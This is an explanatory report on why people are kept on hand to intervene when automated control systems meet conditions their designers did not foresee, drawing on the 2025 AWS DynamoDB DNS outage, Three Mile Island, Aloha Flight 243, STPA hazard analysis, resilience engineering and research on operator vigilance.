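# Human intervention when automated systems meet situations their designers did not foresee

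## What is a situation the designers did not anticipate, and why is a person kept on hand for it?

An automated control system measures the state of a process, such as an aircraft's flight or the pressure in a chemical reactor, and acts on it without a person deciding each step. Designers build the system for the conditions they expect. The organisations that run it usually keep people on hand to watch it and step in when something happens that the designers did not expect. Researchers have studied this arrangement since the 1960s, at first mostly in nuclear plants and aircraft, and it now extends to cloud computing, driverless cars and software agents built on AI models.

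Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computing power and storage, had serious trouble in its Northern Virginia region for more than fourteen hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely Orosz listed Signal, Slack and Zoom among the services that stopped or faltered, along with thousands of websites and apps. The failure illustrates much of this report's subject, and Amazon has described it in unusual detail.

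### How the address records vanished

The trouble began in DynamoDB, a database that customers use directly and many of Amazon's other services depend on. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and gets the numerical address of a machine. DynamoDB has hundreds of these entry machines in each region, and the set changes constantly as machines enter and leave service, so Amazon uses software to update the DNS records.

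AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how that software works. One component, the DNS Planner, monitors the entry machines and periodically produces a plan that lists which addresses to hand out and in what proportions. Another component, the DNS Enactor, applies the plan to the live records. Three copies of the Enactor run independently, each at a separate site, so that losing one site cannot stop the updates. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one already in force. It then updates DynamoDB's public names one at a time.

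That night one Enactor fell far behind. Amazon's written account mentioned only "unusually high delays", and Orosz asked in his newsletter what had caused them. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, answered in a December talk at Amazon's annual re:Invent conference, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors use a lock to take turns. An Enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again, and the waits are normally spread evenly among the Enactors. This time the same Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row.

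Meanwhile the Planner kept producing plans, and a second Enactor applied the newest one to every name on the list, then started a clean-up routine that deletes plans many generations old. At that moment the delayed Enactor applied its own, very old plan to DynamoDB's main regional name. Its check had passed long before and was now out of date, so nothing stopped the old plan from replacing the new one. At 11:48 PM Pacific time, the clean-up routine deleted the old plan, which was now live, and this removed every address under the name.

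The record could have been empty only briefly, since the Enactors keep applying new plans. But to let engineers quickly reverse a bad plan, each update also saved a pointer to the most recently live plan, and the update and the pointer had to succeed or fail together. With the live plan gone, the pointer had no target. The code could not handle that case, so every later update by every Enactor failed, and only a person could repair the records.

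Howard's team received hundreds of alarms, and the engineers needed fifteen minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. They had rehearsed for the Enactors being unable to make progress, but their recovery tools depended on a working Enactor. By 12:38 AM they had identified the DNS records as the source of the outage. By 1:15 they had repaired some internal tools, and at 2:25 they restored the records. Customers could connect again by 2:40, as the empty answers stored in their own systems expired.

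### The failures that followed

Once DynamoDB was back, a second failure emerged in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes through a check that depends on DynamoDB. During the database outage, leases expired. Virtual machines already running were unharmed, but a server without a lease could not accept new ones. At 2:25 the program began renewing leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that renewals timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and acknowledges it had no established procedure for recovering from it.

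The engineers had to work out a solution. They moved carefully to avoid making things worse, and tried several measures. At 4:14 AM they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the management program. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 AM every server had a lease again.

Another part of the system now had a backlog, so new virtual machines started up but received their network settings late. The delay caused errors in the automation of a third service, the Network Load Balancer, which spreads traffic over many machines and removes unhealthy ones. New machines entered service before they could communicate, then alternately failed and passed health checks. Repeatedly removing and returning them created load that slowed the health checks, and the slow checks triggered an automatic failover that took whole blocks of capacity out of use, much of it healthy.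 Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 the engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and stopped the excess connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

According to Kazuya's transcript, the team knew early that a race condition (a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order) had caused the outage, but they didn't know which one. The same software ran in every region, so by 5:38 AM Pacific time they had disabled the DNS automation everywhere. The records stayed unchanged until the engineers had a tested fix, which reached the last region on 28 October.

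### The control loop and the people around it

Safety engineers describe systems like this one as control loops. In the *STPA Handbook*, a 2018 guide to hazard analysis by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, a controller sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about the state of that process. The controller has a process model, which is its stored picture of the process, and a control algorithm, which uses that model to choose an action. If the model is wrong, the action can be unsafe even though no component has broken. One of the handbook's examples is a car whose controller has Park stored as the current gear when the car is in Reverse. The delayed Enactor at Amazon also had a wrong model. It treated its plan as the newest, which had been true when it checked but no longer was.

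Loops also sit on top of one another. An aircraft's automation controls the engines and flaps, and the flight crew controls the automation. At Amazon, the Planner and the Enactors together formed the automated controller, the part of the system that reads its state and chooses actions without a person deciding each one. The engineers on call were the operators, the people who supervise an automated system while it runs and can act on it. The designers had decided earlier what the controller would measure and how it would respond. The operators and designers belonged to the same company and partly to the same team, an advantage over an airliner's crew, who cannot call the autopilot's designers.

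The design envelope is the range of conditions that designers assume and build for. Amazon's envelope included an Enactor that ran a little behind the others and briefly put back an older plan. Howard's team had considered that case and judged it harmless because a newer plan would soon follow. The plan that went live was outside the envelope because it was, in Howard's words, "much older than we ever imagined". Nobody had set that limit on purpose, and probably nobody could have said beforehand where it was.

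An unanticipated situation is a condition, or a combination of conditions, for which the designers provided no correct response. Whether it surprises anyone doesn't matter. A storm can astonish a pilot and still be well within what the autopilot's designers allowed for, and an operator may have half expected a fault for years that the controller still cannot handle.

A person intervenes by stopping, overriding or replacing what the automated controller is doing. The Amazon engineers did all three in one night. They installed DNS records themselves when the Enactors could not, overrode the load balancers' failover, and stopped the DNS automation in regions where it was still working.

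That last step was possible because the automation had a safe state, a condition in which the hazard is absent or small. Amazon could not readily add capacity to DynamoDB while the records were frozen, but it plans capacity weeks ahead and could tolerate this for some days. Many systems lack such a convenient safe state. A plant may be easy to shut down, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. A state is also safe only with respect to a particular hazard, as Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) illustrates with aborted landings. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may wave off a landing, because the sky around the ship is usually almost empty and going around again is nearly always safe. At a busy city airport, however, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

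### Three kinds of situation

"Unexpected" is too broad a term to be useful by itself. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) sorted events in industrial plants by how new they are to operators and to designers. Some are routine. Others are rare for operators, but designers have foreseen them and supplied a procedure or an automatic response. The rest are new to both, and operators have to improvise. To explain why a person stands by, it helps to use slightly different categories: hazards that designers foresaw and deliberately left to people, familiar faults in a combination that nobody foresaw, and conditions that nobody had conceived of.

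A hazard that designers foresee and leave to people is not strictly an unanticipated situation, since the designers planned for a person to respond, even though they could not know when it would occur. Paries and Somvang (2017), in *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*, a report for Sweden's nuclear regulator, cite a study of anaesthetists who made this distinction. The anaesthetists had envisaged some emergencies before the operation, without knowing whether or when they would happen, but had not thought of others at all. At Amazon, the designers expected that a bad plan would go live some day, and saved the pointer so that an operator could switch back. They had also foreseen that the Enactors might stall, and had practised for it.

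The race between the Enactors arose from a combination of a slow Enactor, an old plan and a clean-up routine, all ordinary things that the designers had considered individually. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), a post on a blog about software failures, lists five mechanisms involved in the outage: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the saved pointer. Engineers had added each to make the system more reliable. The combination was a latent fault, a flaw already present that had not yet done visible harm. When the team later built a mathematical model of the system, they found that the original design had been sound and that small subsequent changes had introduced the fault.

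The failures in EC2 and the load balancers also belong with the combinations, though the published evidence for this is thinner. Expiring leases, long queues and late network settings are everyday troubles in a data centre, but AWS lacked a response to nearly all the leases in a region expiring together. Its remedies include new tests for the lease-recovery process, on top of its existing scale testing, which suggests that the existing tests had not put that process under this kind of strain. The load balancers' failover worked as designed, but it was designed for machines that were really failing, and it was acting on reports about machines that were mostly fine.

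In the Amazon case, the best candidate for a situation nobody had conceived of is the state in which the live plan did not exist. The designers had provided for a bad plan and for an old plan, but the code had no correct way to deal with the absence of any plan. Still, a pointer with no target is one of the most common faults in programming, and any engineer on the team would have recognised it at once if someone had asked about it. Nothing at Amazon was as strange as the examples Paries and Somvang give of what they call "ignorance of what", where the phenomenon is not yet part of anyone's model of the world, such as mad cow disease before its discovery or the attacks of 11 September 2001.

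Whether a failure was unanticipated depends on whose knowledge counts. Amazon had no procedure for the collapse in EC2, but researchers already had a name for failures of that type. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) defines a metastable failure as one in which a trigger pushes a system into a degraded state that persists after the trigger has gone. The lease backlog fits that description because it lasted about three hours longer than the DNS fault. The same paper cites an earlier survey in which at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable. Someone who knew that literature could have predicted this general type of collapse. It would have been much harder to predict that it would strike the lease manager after a database outage of two and a half hours, and an operator needs nearly that much detail to have a procedure ready.

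### The tasks left over

A person is kept on hand partly because the automation handles everything else so well. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant, Roman Siewko, as putting AWS's availability at 99.84 per cent over the year to 25 October 2025. The other 0.16 per cent is about fourteen hours, roughly the length of this one outage. If the figure is right, nearly all of the year's downtime came from a single night when the system met conditions it was not designed for.

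*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of what this means for the people involved. It deals mainly with process industries, where a few operators supervise a largely automatic plant. Bainbridge observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove him from the system. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems, and a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves him "to do the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate".

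The operator's tasks are the ones left over from automation, rather than ones chosen because people are good at them. Bainbridge warned that the operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of these tasks and little support. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so the operator has to supply what they omit. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. She also argued that operators lose the skills they will need through lack of practice. She still expected people to remain involved, partly because some operations are not worth the cost of automating and partly because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human in them.

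Her description fits Amazon's DNS system well forty-two years later. The designers built the Enactor to work through any regional disaster they could think of, so people were left to cope when the Enactor itself failed. The plans had long machine-generated identifiers instead of readable names because only software was supposed to handle them. Howard said this was technically the right decision, but that it slowed down tired engineers in the middle of the night.

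Vicente and Rasmussen report that researchers at the Risø laboratory in Denmark reviewed 29 serious cases in the nuclear industry and 100 accidents in air transport, and traced the errors behind them to unfamiliar situations that designers had not foreseen or could not have foreseen. Because such reviews start from failures, they cannot show how often operators successfully handled equally unfamiliar situations, since those successes are seldom reported.

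Bainbridge's observation leaves open whether people can notice that the system has left the conditions it was designed for, whether they can act well once they notice, and whether they should act at all, given that the machine is usually right. These questions need separate answers, though discussions of "human oversight" often combine them. At Amazon the outage was obvious, but tracing it to the DNS records took fifty minutes. The engineers then acted well in EC2 without a procedure, though nearly two hours passed between the return of the database and the step that worked. Whether to act was perhaps the hardest question with the load balancers, where the automation was still running but the health reports had become unreliable. Switching off the failover put healthy machines back to work, but for four and a half hours no automatic mechanism would have moved traffic away from a site that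 had really failed.

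## Why can designers not foresee every situation?

Amazon's engineers had thought about slow Enactors, old plans and clean-up routines, but not about all three at once. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, built a theory of accidents around such oversights. Other researchers have since described other ways careful designers go wrong. The real plant may differ from the design, the system may change after the designers finish, or the engineering knowledge they relied on may turn out to be false.

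### Faults that combine

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and published it as *Normal Accidents* in 1984. Its two central ideas are interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines a system as interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or immediately understand, and as tightly coupled when its parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one rapidly affects the rest.

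Either property is tolerable without the other. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) gives universities and assembly lines as examples. A university has many interacting parts, but trouble in the sociology department doesn't immediately spread to physics. A whole assembly line stops when one station fails, but its workings are simple enough to follow. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, such as a nuclear plant, small faults will sometimes combine into an accident that nobody could have predicted. He called these accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable, though they are rare.

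In Downer's summary of Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, moisture from a blocked water filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cold water into the cooling system. The backup valves were closed too, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have alerted the operators. These are ordinary problems in a large plant, and none would have seemed alarming by itself.

Designers cannot realistically check every combination of faults. Suppose a plant has 100 possible small faults. They form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs and 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 triples. An analyst who examined one triple an hour, day and night, would need more than eighteen years to finish. If the order of events matters, as it did at Amazon, each triple can occur in six orders, which makes 970,200 sequences. There are also 3.9 million groups of four, even if order is ignored.

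Designers are also tempted to ignore any one combination because it is very improbable. Suppose each of the 100 faults is present 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A particular set of three is then present together one-millionth of the time, but at least three faults are present together about 8 per cent of the time, or nearly two hours a day. Most of these combinations do no harm, but designers struggle to know which few will.

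Real faults are often not independent. Dulac and colleagues mention a Lockheed L-1011 that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight out of Miami because mechanics had left the O-rings (sealing rings) off all three oil plugs. Backups can also cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build a complex, tightly coupled system if an accident in it would be catastrophic enough.

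### The plant on paper and the plant as built

Even a fairly simple plant can surprise its designers, because they have to design it before it exists. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes the designer's model of a plant, the operator's model, and the plant itself. In her example, the designer assumes an average closing time for a valve, but real valves vary in manufacture and material, so some close faster and others more slowly. The designer's idealised model then becomes the basis for the operators' instructions and training.

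Suppose the valves take three seconds to close on average, and the instructions tell operators to wait four seconds before starting a pump. That wait is long enough for the plant as designed. But if one valve in the real plant takes five seconds, an operator who follows the instructions exactly will start the pump while the valve is still partly open, and an automated controller that relies on the same figure will do so every time.

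Operators learn the designer's model in training, then correct it through experience. Someone who has worked with the slow valve for a year knows to wait longer. Leveson argues that operators can learn the current limits of safe behaviour only by experimenting, which means occasionally crossing them. She wants designers to allow for such experiments. Automation that takes operators "out of the loop" also deprives them of the feedback they need to keep their models accurate.

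Her claim is most convincing where a small overstep has a small, visible effect, such as a rattling pipe. Operators can exceed many limits without any such warning. In *Safety-III*, a paper about hospitals and other complex systems, Leveson (2026) acknowledges that people who skip a step and see no harm conclude that skipping it is safe. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with gradual changes in how operators worked, gave a patient a massive overdose. Operators can therefore learn from experience how a machine usually behaves and still badly misjudge how dangerous it is.

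### Changes after the design is finished

A design that is sound when it enters service can also become unsafe later. Dulac and colleagues describe the contamination of the public water supply in Walkerton, Ontario, which made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. A government laboratory originally tested the water. The government closed the laboratory and private companies took over the testing, but no rule required them to report bacterial contamination to the responsible ministries. The Minister of Health received no reports of a problem and believed the town's water was better than it was.

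The tests continued after the change, but the ministries no longer received the bad results, so the lack of reports looked to them like good news. Dulac and colleagues use the term "asynchronous evolution" for a change in one part of a system without matching changes in the parts that depend on it.

The designers of Ontario's water controls could hardly have predicted the laboratory's closure. But they could have written down their assumption that whoever tests the water will report contamination, and someone could have checked that assumption when the laboratory closed. Dulac and colleagues also take some comfort from Jens Rasmussen's argument that people under pressure to save time and money adapt in a consistent direction, so defences tend to weaken systematically. If he is right, designers can predict the general drift even when they can't predict the individual steps.

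The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that every complex system contains several latent faults at any time, and that the mix keeps changing because of new technology, reorganisation and even efforts to remove faults. Amazon's DNS software fits this description, since small changes to a sound design had introduced the fault.

### When accepted knowledge is wrong

A designer who checked every combination, measured every valve and reviewed every change could still rely on a false theory. Downer uses the term "epistemic accident" for an accident that happens because a technical assumption proves wrong, even though engineers had good reasons to hold it. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243.

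On 28 April 1988 the aircraft, a Boeing 737, had just reached 24,000 feet on its way from Hilo to Honolulu when about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, to her death. The pilots landed on Maui, and the other 94 people on board survived, eight of them with serious injuries.

Boeing had divided the fuselage skin into panels ten inches square, using strips called tear straps. When a crack reached a strap, it was supposed to change direction, so that a flap of skin would open and release the air while the structure held. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as they had predicted. They also pressurised and depressurised a half-section of fuselage 150,000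 times, twice the design-life goal, and found no major cracks.

*Boeing 737-200*, a case history by the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, explains how the skin joints on early 737s failed. Boeing joined overlapping sheets of skin with both adhesive and rivets, and intended the adhesive to carry the load from cabin pressure. The adhesive was difficult to apply properly, and in places it did not hold. Moisture got in, and corrosion separated the sheets further. The rivets then had to carry the load. The sharp edges of their holes concentrated the stress, and small cracks grew from many neighbouring holes. Such cracks are hard to detect, and they can join quite suddenly into a single long one.

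Downer points out that Boeing had tested a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory, whereas Aloha's aircraft was nineteen years old, had poor bonding and flew in warm, salty air. No manufacturer could test hundreds of aircraft for decades in every climate, so the engineers had to decide which conditions mattered, and they relied on the existing theory of metal fatigue. The tests therefore left out conditions whose importance the theory had missed.

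Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with the accidents Perrow described. Engineers learn nothing new about valves from a stuck valve, and the coincidence at Three Mile Island will probably never recur. But a false belief about cracks affects every aircraft whose design is based on it, so the accident is likely to recur until someone finds the cause. Two de Havilland Comets broke up in January and April 1954, and investigators concluded that the cause was probably the same. Downer expects epistemic accidents mostly in innovative designs, where engineers have little experience. He also thinks engineers learn far more from them, as they did about fatigue after Aloha.

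### Was the Aloha accident unforeseeable?

Downer describes epistemic accidents as unpredictable and unavoidable, and argues that Aloha's warning signs were visible only in retrospect, but the FAA's history makes this hard to accept in full. Airlines first reported corrosion in the bonded joints in 1970. Boeing abandoned the design in 1972, and in 1974 advised airlines to inspect the joints for fatigue cracks, although nobody had yet found one in service. In 1981 another 737 broke up in flight over Taiwan because of corrosion, though in the lower fuselage.

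By 1987 airlines had found cracks along four of the joints, and Boeing issued an alert with instructions for inspecting twelve. The FAA required inspection of only two. An FAA employee later testified that the agency had chosen the joints most likely to crack according to its statistics, and had also considered how much work a wider order would involve. Boeing's alert covered the joint that failed on Flight 243, but the FAA's order did not.

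Aloha's maintenance increased the danger. The airline scheduled it by flying hours, but fuselage cracks grow mainly with each cycle of pressurisation. Aloha's short flights accumulated cycles about twice as fast as Boeing had assumed. In December 1987 FAA inspectors found that the airline had no adequate system for assuring maintenance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aloha Maintenance Checks Inadequate, FAA Found*. The airline's president replied that the inspection had dealt with procedures and record keeping rather than equipment. On the day of the accident, a passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding and didn't tell the crew.

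The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, mainly blamed the airline. Its report, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, gives the probable cause as the maintenance programme's failure to detect the damage, and lists the FAA's narrow order among the contributing factors. The board split four to one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*.

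Boeing wrote its alert before the accident, so the warning is not a product of hindsight. Engineers had not appreciated that small cracks could join quickly enough to defeat the tear straps. They trusted the straps, so a special inspection programme for older aircraft left out this part of the skin on the grounds that any damage would be obvious. Downer is therefore right that a reasonable belief was false. Still, inspecting all the joints, as Boeing advised, could have prevented the accident even if nobody had corrected that belief. But it might not have been enough at Aloha, which had missed detectable cracks in a joint where inspection was already compulsory.

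Perrow's combinations and Downer's fallible theories are good reasons to believe that some accidents will always escape prediction. They cannot establish that any particular accident was unforeseeable, which depends on what people knew at the time. Leveson accepts that some accidents will always escape prediction, but disagrees with Perrow about what follows from this. In *Safety III* (2020), she writes that in forty years she has never met an engineer who believed it possible to foresee and prevent everything.

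### Starting from the hazard

Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow was pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Designers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify the system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the airspace into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Similarly, shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

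Leveson's 2026 paper gives an example from hospitals, where staff might connect a tube to the wrong line because they are tired, rushed or badly trained, or for some reason nobody has thought of. Using connectors that do not fit each other for medication, oxygen and feeding tubes eliminates this kind of accident whatever the reason, but the hospital gives up the convenience and lower cost of universal connectors.

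Her method for finding such measures is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and work back to the control actions that could cause them. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999, makes a convenient small example. As Dulac and colleagues explain, its legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software interpreted these as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as specified, so a search for broken components would have found nothing. An STPA analysis could proceed like this:

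1. The loss is the destruction of the spacecraft, and the hazard is that it reaches the surface too fast. To prevent this, the engines must stay on until it lands.
2. The analysts draw the control loop. The software is the controller, the engines carry out its commands, and sensors in the legs provide feedback about contact with the ground.
3. They examine each command, including the one that shuts down the engines. They ask whether it would be dangerous for the software to omit it, to give it at all, or to give it at the wrong time. (For a command that lasts, they also ask about stopping too soon or continuing too long.) Shutting down the engines above the surface would cause a crash.
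4. They ask why the software might do that. One answer is that its process model could wrongly contain the information that the spacecraft has landed, because of a false signal from the legs.

Engineers could try to list everything that might cause a false contact signal, such as unfolding legs, vibration or an electrical fault. Alternatively, they could require the software to ignore all contact signals, including stored ones, until a separate measurement confirms that the ground is close. An analyst who had never thought about the legs unfolding could still have written that requirement. However, the software would then depend on the height measurement, so the analysts would have to ask the same questions about that.

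The analysis is easy when the cause of an accident is already known, so uses of STPA on systems not yet in service are better evidence. MIT's list of STPA research includes a 2025 thesis by Wataru Suzuki on plans to partly automate the Tokaido Shinkansen, a Japanese high-speed railway. Suzuki found that a train could depart with an undetected passenger between its doors and the platform doors even if every component was working. In a 2024 evaluation on the same list, specialists from the FAA, NASA and three other aviation bodies applied STPA to real systems and identified both benefits and limitations. John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, co-wrote the evaluation, so it is not fully independent.

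Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, evaluated the STPA method of hazard analysis for the most advanced AI systems and observed that the companies developing them do not describe in detail any structured approach to hazards.

STPA is probably most useful against unexpected interactions and mistaken process models, because analysts look for these directly. It can also help with later changes if someone records the assumptions and checks them. False engineering knowledge is harder to catch with STPA. Analysts studying the 737 would have found a safety constraint on fuselage cracks, tear straps to enforce it, and tests that seemed to confirm that the straps worked. They might well have asked what would happen if the straps failed, and that question alone could have led to more inspections. But they could not have learned from STPA how cracks behave in old,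 corroded aluminium.

### People as the remedy

Resilience engineering, a school of safety research, focuses on the gaps that designers leave despite their best efforts. Its leading figures include Cook, the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, and David Woods, who studies how people work with machines. They hold that every design is incomplete and that the people who run the system make up for what is missing.

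Cook writes that complex systems normally run with many flaws, and keep working because they have backups and people compensate. Operators reduce the exposure of vulnerable parts, move resources to where they expect demand, prepare ways to retreat, and watch for early signs that performance is changing. In his view, operators stop most of the failures that get past the technical defences. Hollnagel recommends Safety-II, in which an organisation tries to ensure that "as many things as possible go right" and studies everyday successful work to understand how people achieve this.

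Leveson called Safety-II "a giant step backward" in 2020, particularly if it takes resources from methods that work better. She considers its terms too vague: a chemical plant can produce more and pollute more on the same day, so more things going right need not mean fewer going wrong. She also doubts that people learn much about danger from success; hundreds of treatments with the Therac-25 did not reveal its flaw.

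Her most important objection for automated systems is that operators can adapt only if the design lets them. Drawing on Rasmussen, she sets out three conditions for this in her 2026 paper. Operators must be able to tell that a hazardous state, or a precursor to one, has occurred. They need accurate information about the system in time to use it. They also need a way to prevent the loss, such as an override or a means of reaching a safe state. In 2011, a tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The operators were highly trained, but without power they lost their instruments and much of the equipment they needed to respond.

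Fukushima is a strong argument against relying on people instead of design, but it is not clear that Leveson's opponents propose this. According to Leveson, Hollnagel wants organisations to continue their existing safety practices alongside Safety-II. The operators Cook describes prepare ways to retreat in advance, which is a form of design. Leveson also says engineers keep people in automated systems because no one can define the safe action for every situation. She concedes that designing for the unforeseen may not always be possible. Dulac and colleagues even list Woods among the researchers who favour a systems approach like theirs.

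Leveson and resilience engineers therefore disagree about how much of a system's dangerous behaviour analysts can predict. Leveson thinks they can predict enough for hazard analysis to deserve most of the effort. Resilience engineers expect more surprises and would put more effort into preparing people for them.

### What evidence would favour either side?

Leveson attributes aviation's safety to systematic engineering. Downer attributes much of it to lessons from decades of accidents, which remained relevant because manufacturers changed their designs slowly. A resilience engineer could point to crews who handled problems before they became accidents. Low accident rates alone cannot show which explanation is right, and each may be partly true.

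In a better test, analysts would apply STPA to several systems before they entered service and give the resulting list of scenarios to an independent body. After some years, other people would compare the list with the incidents that had occurred. Leveson's view would gain support if most incidents matched a scenario specific enough to have prompted a design change. The resilience engineers would have the stronger case if many incidents were missing from the list or matched only very broad entries. The people making the comparison would also have to consider the list's length, because some entries in a list of many thousands would match by chance.

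MIT's list includes a blind study that compared STPA with HAZOP, an older method of hazard analysis. Studies like this can show which method finds more hazards, but not how many hazards both miss.

Evidence about successful rescues would also help. If operators often recovered when the designers had given them no relevant display or control, human adaptability would explain much of their success. Recoveries mainly where Leveson's three conditions held would instead support her emphasis on design. But organisations seldom report such recoveries.

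## How does anyone notice that something is wrong while it is happening?

The fault at Amazon was obvious to its engineers because every DynamoDB address vanished at once and hundreds of alarms went off. Many faults are much less obvious at first, and a good automated controller can keep them hard to notice for a long time.

### Faults hidden by compensation

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so that operators see no trend until the process is beyond control. Suppose a plant draws 60 litres a minute from a water tank that must stay 200 centimetres deep. Each centimetre of depth holds ten litres. An automated controller keeps the level steady by adjusting a pump that can deliver up to 100 litres a minute. At minute 0 the tank starts to leak, and the leak grows by one litre per minute every minute. The level stays at 200 centimetres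 for the first 40 minutes because the controller speeds up the pump to match the leak. The pump then reaches its limit and the level starts to fall, dropping 20 centimetres by minute 60.

| Minute | Leak (litres a minute) | Pump flow (litres a minute) | Level on the display (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| 40 | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 195 |
| 60 | 60 | 100 | 180 |
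| 70 | 70 | 100 | 155 |

For the first forty minutes, an operator watching the level sees a steady 200 centimetres. Then the pump reaches its limit, and the level falls by 5, 15 and 25 centimetres over the next three ten-minute periods. An alarm set at 180 centimetres would sound at minute 60, when the leak is as large as the plant's whole normal demand. With the pump fixed at 60 litres a minute, the same alarm would have sounded at minute 20, when the leak was a third of that size.

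In the meantime, the controller kept the plant supplied with all the water it needed. Anyone who looked at the pump flow instead of the level could have seen the leak from the start. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automation also monitor variables for unusual movement.

An alarm on the pump flow would do this, but somebody has to choose its limit. Suppose the plant's demand normally varies between 50 and 70 litres a minute. An alarm set at 65 would often give false alarms, sounding when there was no leak. An alarm set at 75 would avoid that and still catch the growing leak between minute 5 and minute 25, depending on demand. However, it would miss a leak that stopped growing at 4 litres a minute, where a miss means failing to detect a real problem.

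Bainbridge also thought automatic systems should "fail obviously" instead of getting gradually worse. Her advice is hard to follow completely, because designers install controllers to smooth out disturbances. The tank's designers could at least have the controller report how much of the pump's capacity it was using.

### Watching reliable automation

Organisations often rely on people to watch the displays for problems the alarms don't cover. Bainbridge thought people could not do this for rare faults. From vigilance experiments published in 1950, she concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She thought alarms had to monitor for these faults instead, but then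 somebody had to notice when an alarm stopped working.

She was probably too pessimistic about the half hour. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study of professional air traffic controllers, cites an experiment in which people's detection of targets fell by 15 per cent over thirty minutes of a monotonous task. But air traffic controllers' shifts regularly exceed six hours, according to *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review of the research. The review concludes that sedentary work with constant demands on attention reliably makes people worse at detection.

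Monotony is only part of the explanation. In a 1993 paper, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported experiments in which people monitored automation that sometimes failed while they also did other tasks. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about twenty minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The problem therefore seems to come largely from competing tasks. The researchers called the effect "complacency", though it may be sensible for someone with several tasks to check less often on the one that seldom needs attention.

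*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews decades of experiments on detecting failures. In one, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while looking after an engine display. They detected 70 per cent of engine malfunctions when they did that job manually, but under 40 per cent when they monitored automation doing it. Among pilots the rate was below 60 per cent. In another experiment, people detected a smaller share of failures when the automation was more reliable.

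More reliable automation can still be worthwhile even if operators catch a smaller share of its failures. If operators catch 70 of one controller's 100 failures a year but only four of a better controller's ten, switching to the better one cuts unnoticed failures from 30 a year to six. But each failure is then twice as likely to go unnoticed, so a designer who assumes that operators will still catch 70% of failures will overestimate the benefit.

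The form of the failure also affects whether and how quickly people notice it. In a 1968 experiment that Gawron describes, pilots in a simulator flew approaches to landing on autopilot. Sometimes the autopilot drifted slowly off course, and sometimes it stopped controlling the aircraft (a silent failure). The pilots missed 5 of 216 drifts and 39 of 216 silent failures. Without a warning light, they took about seven seconds on average to detect a drift and nearly sixteen to detect a silent failure. In a 1997 experiment, 24 pilots took between one and five seconds to react when the aircraft rolled rapidly. When an instrument showing the aircraft's attitude drifted slowly, they took from 13 seconds to more than four minutes.

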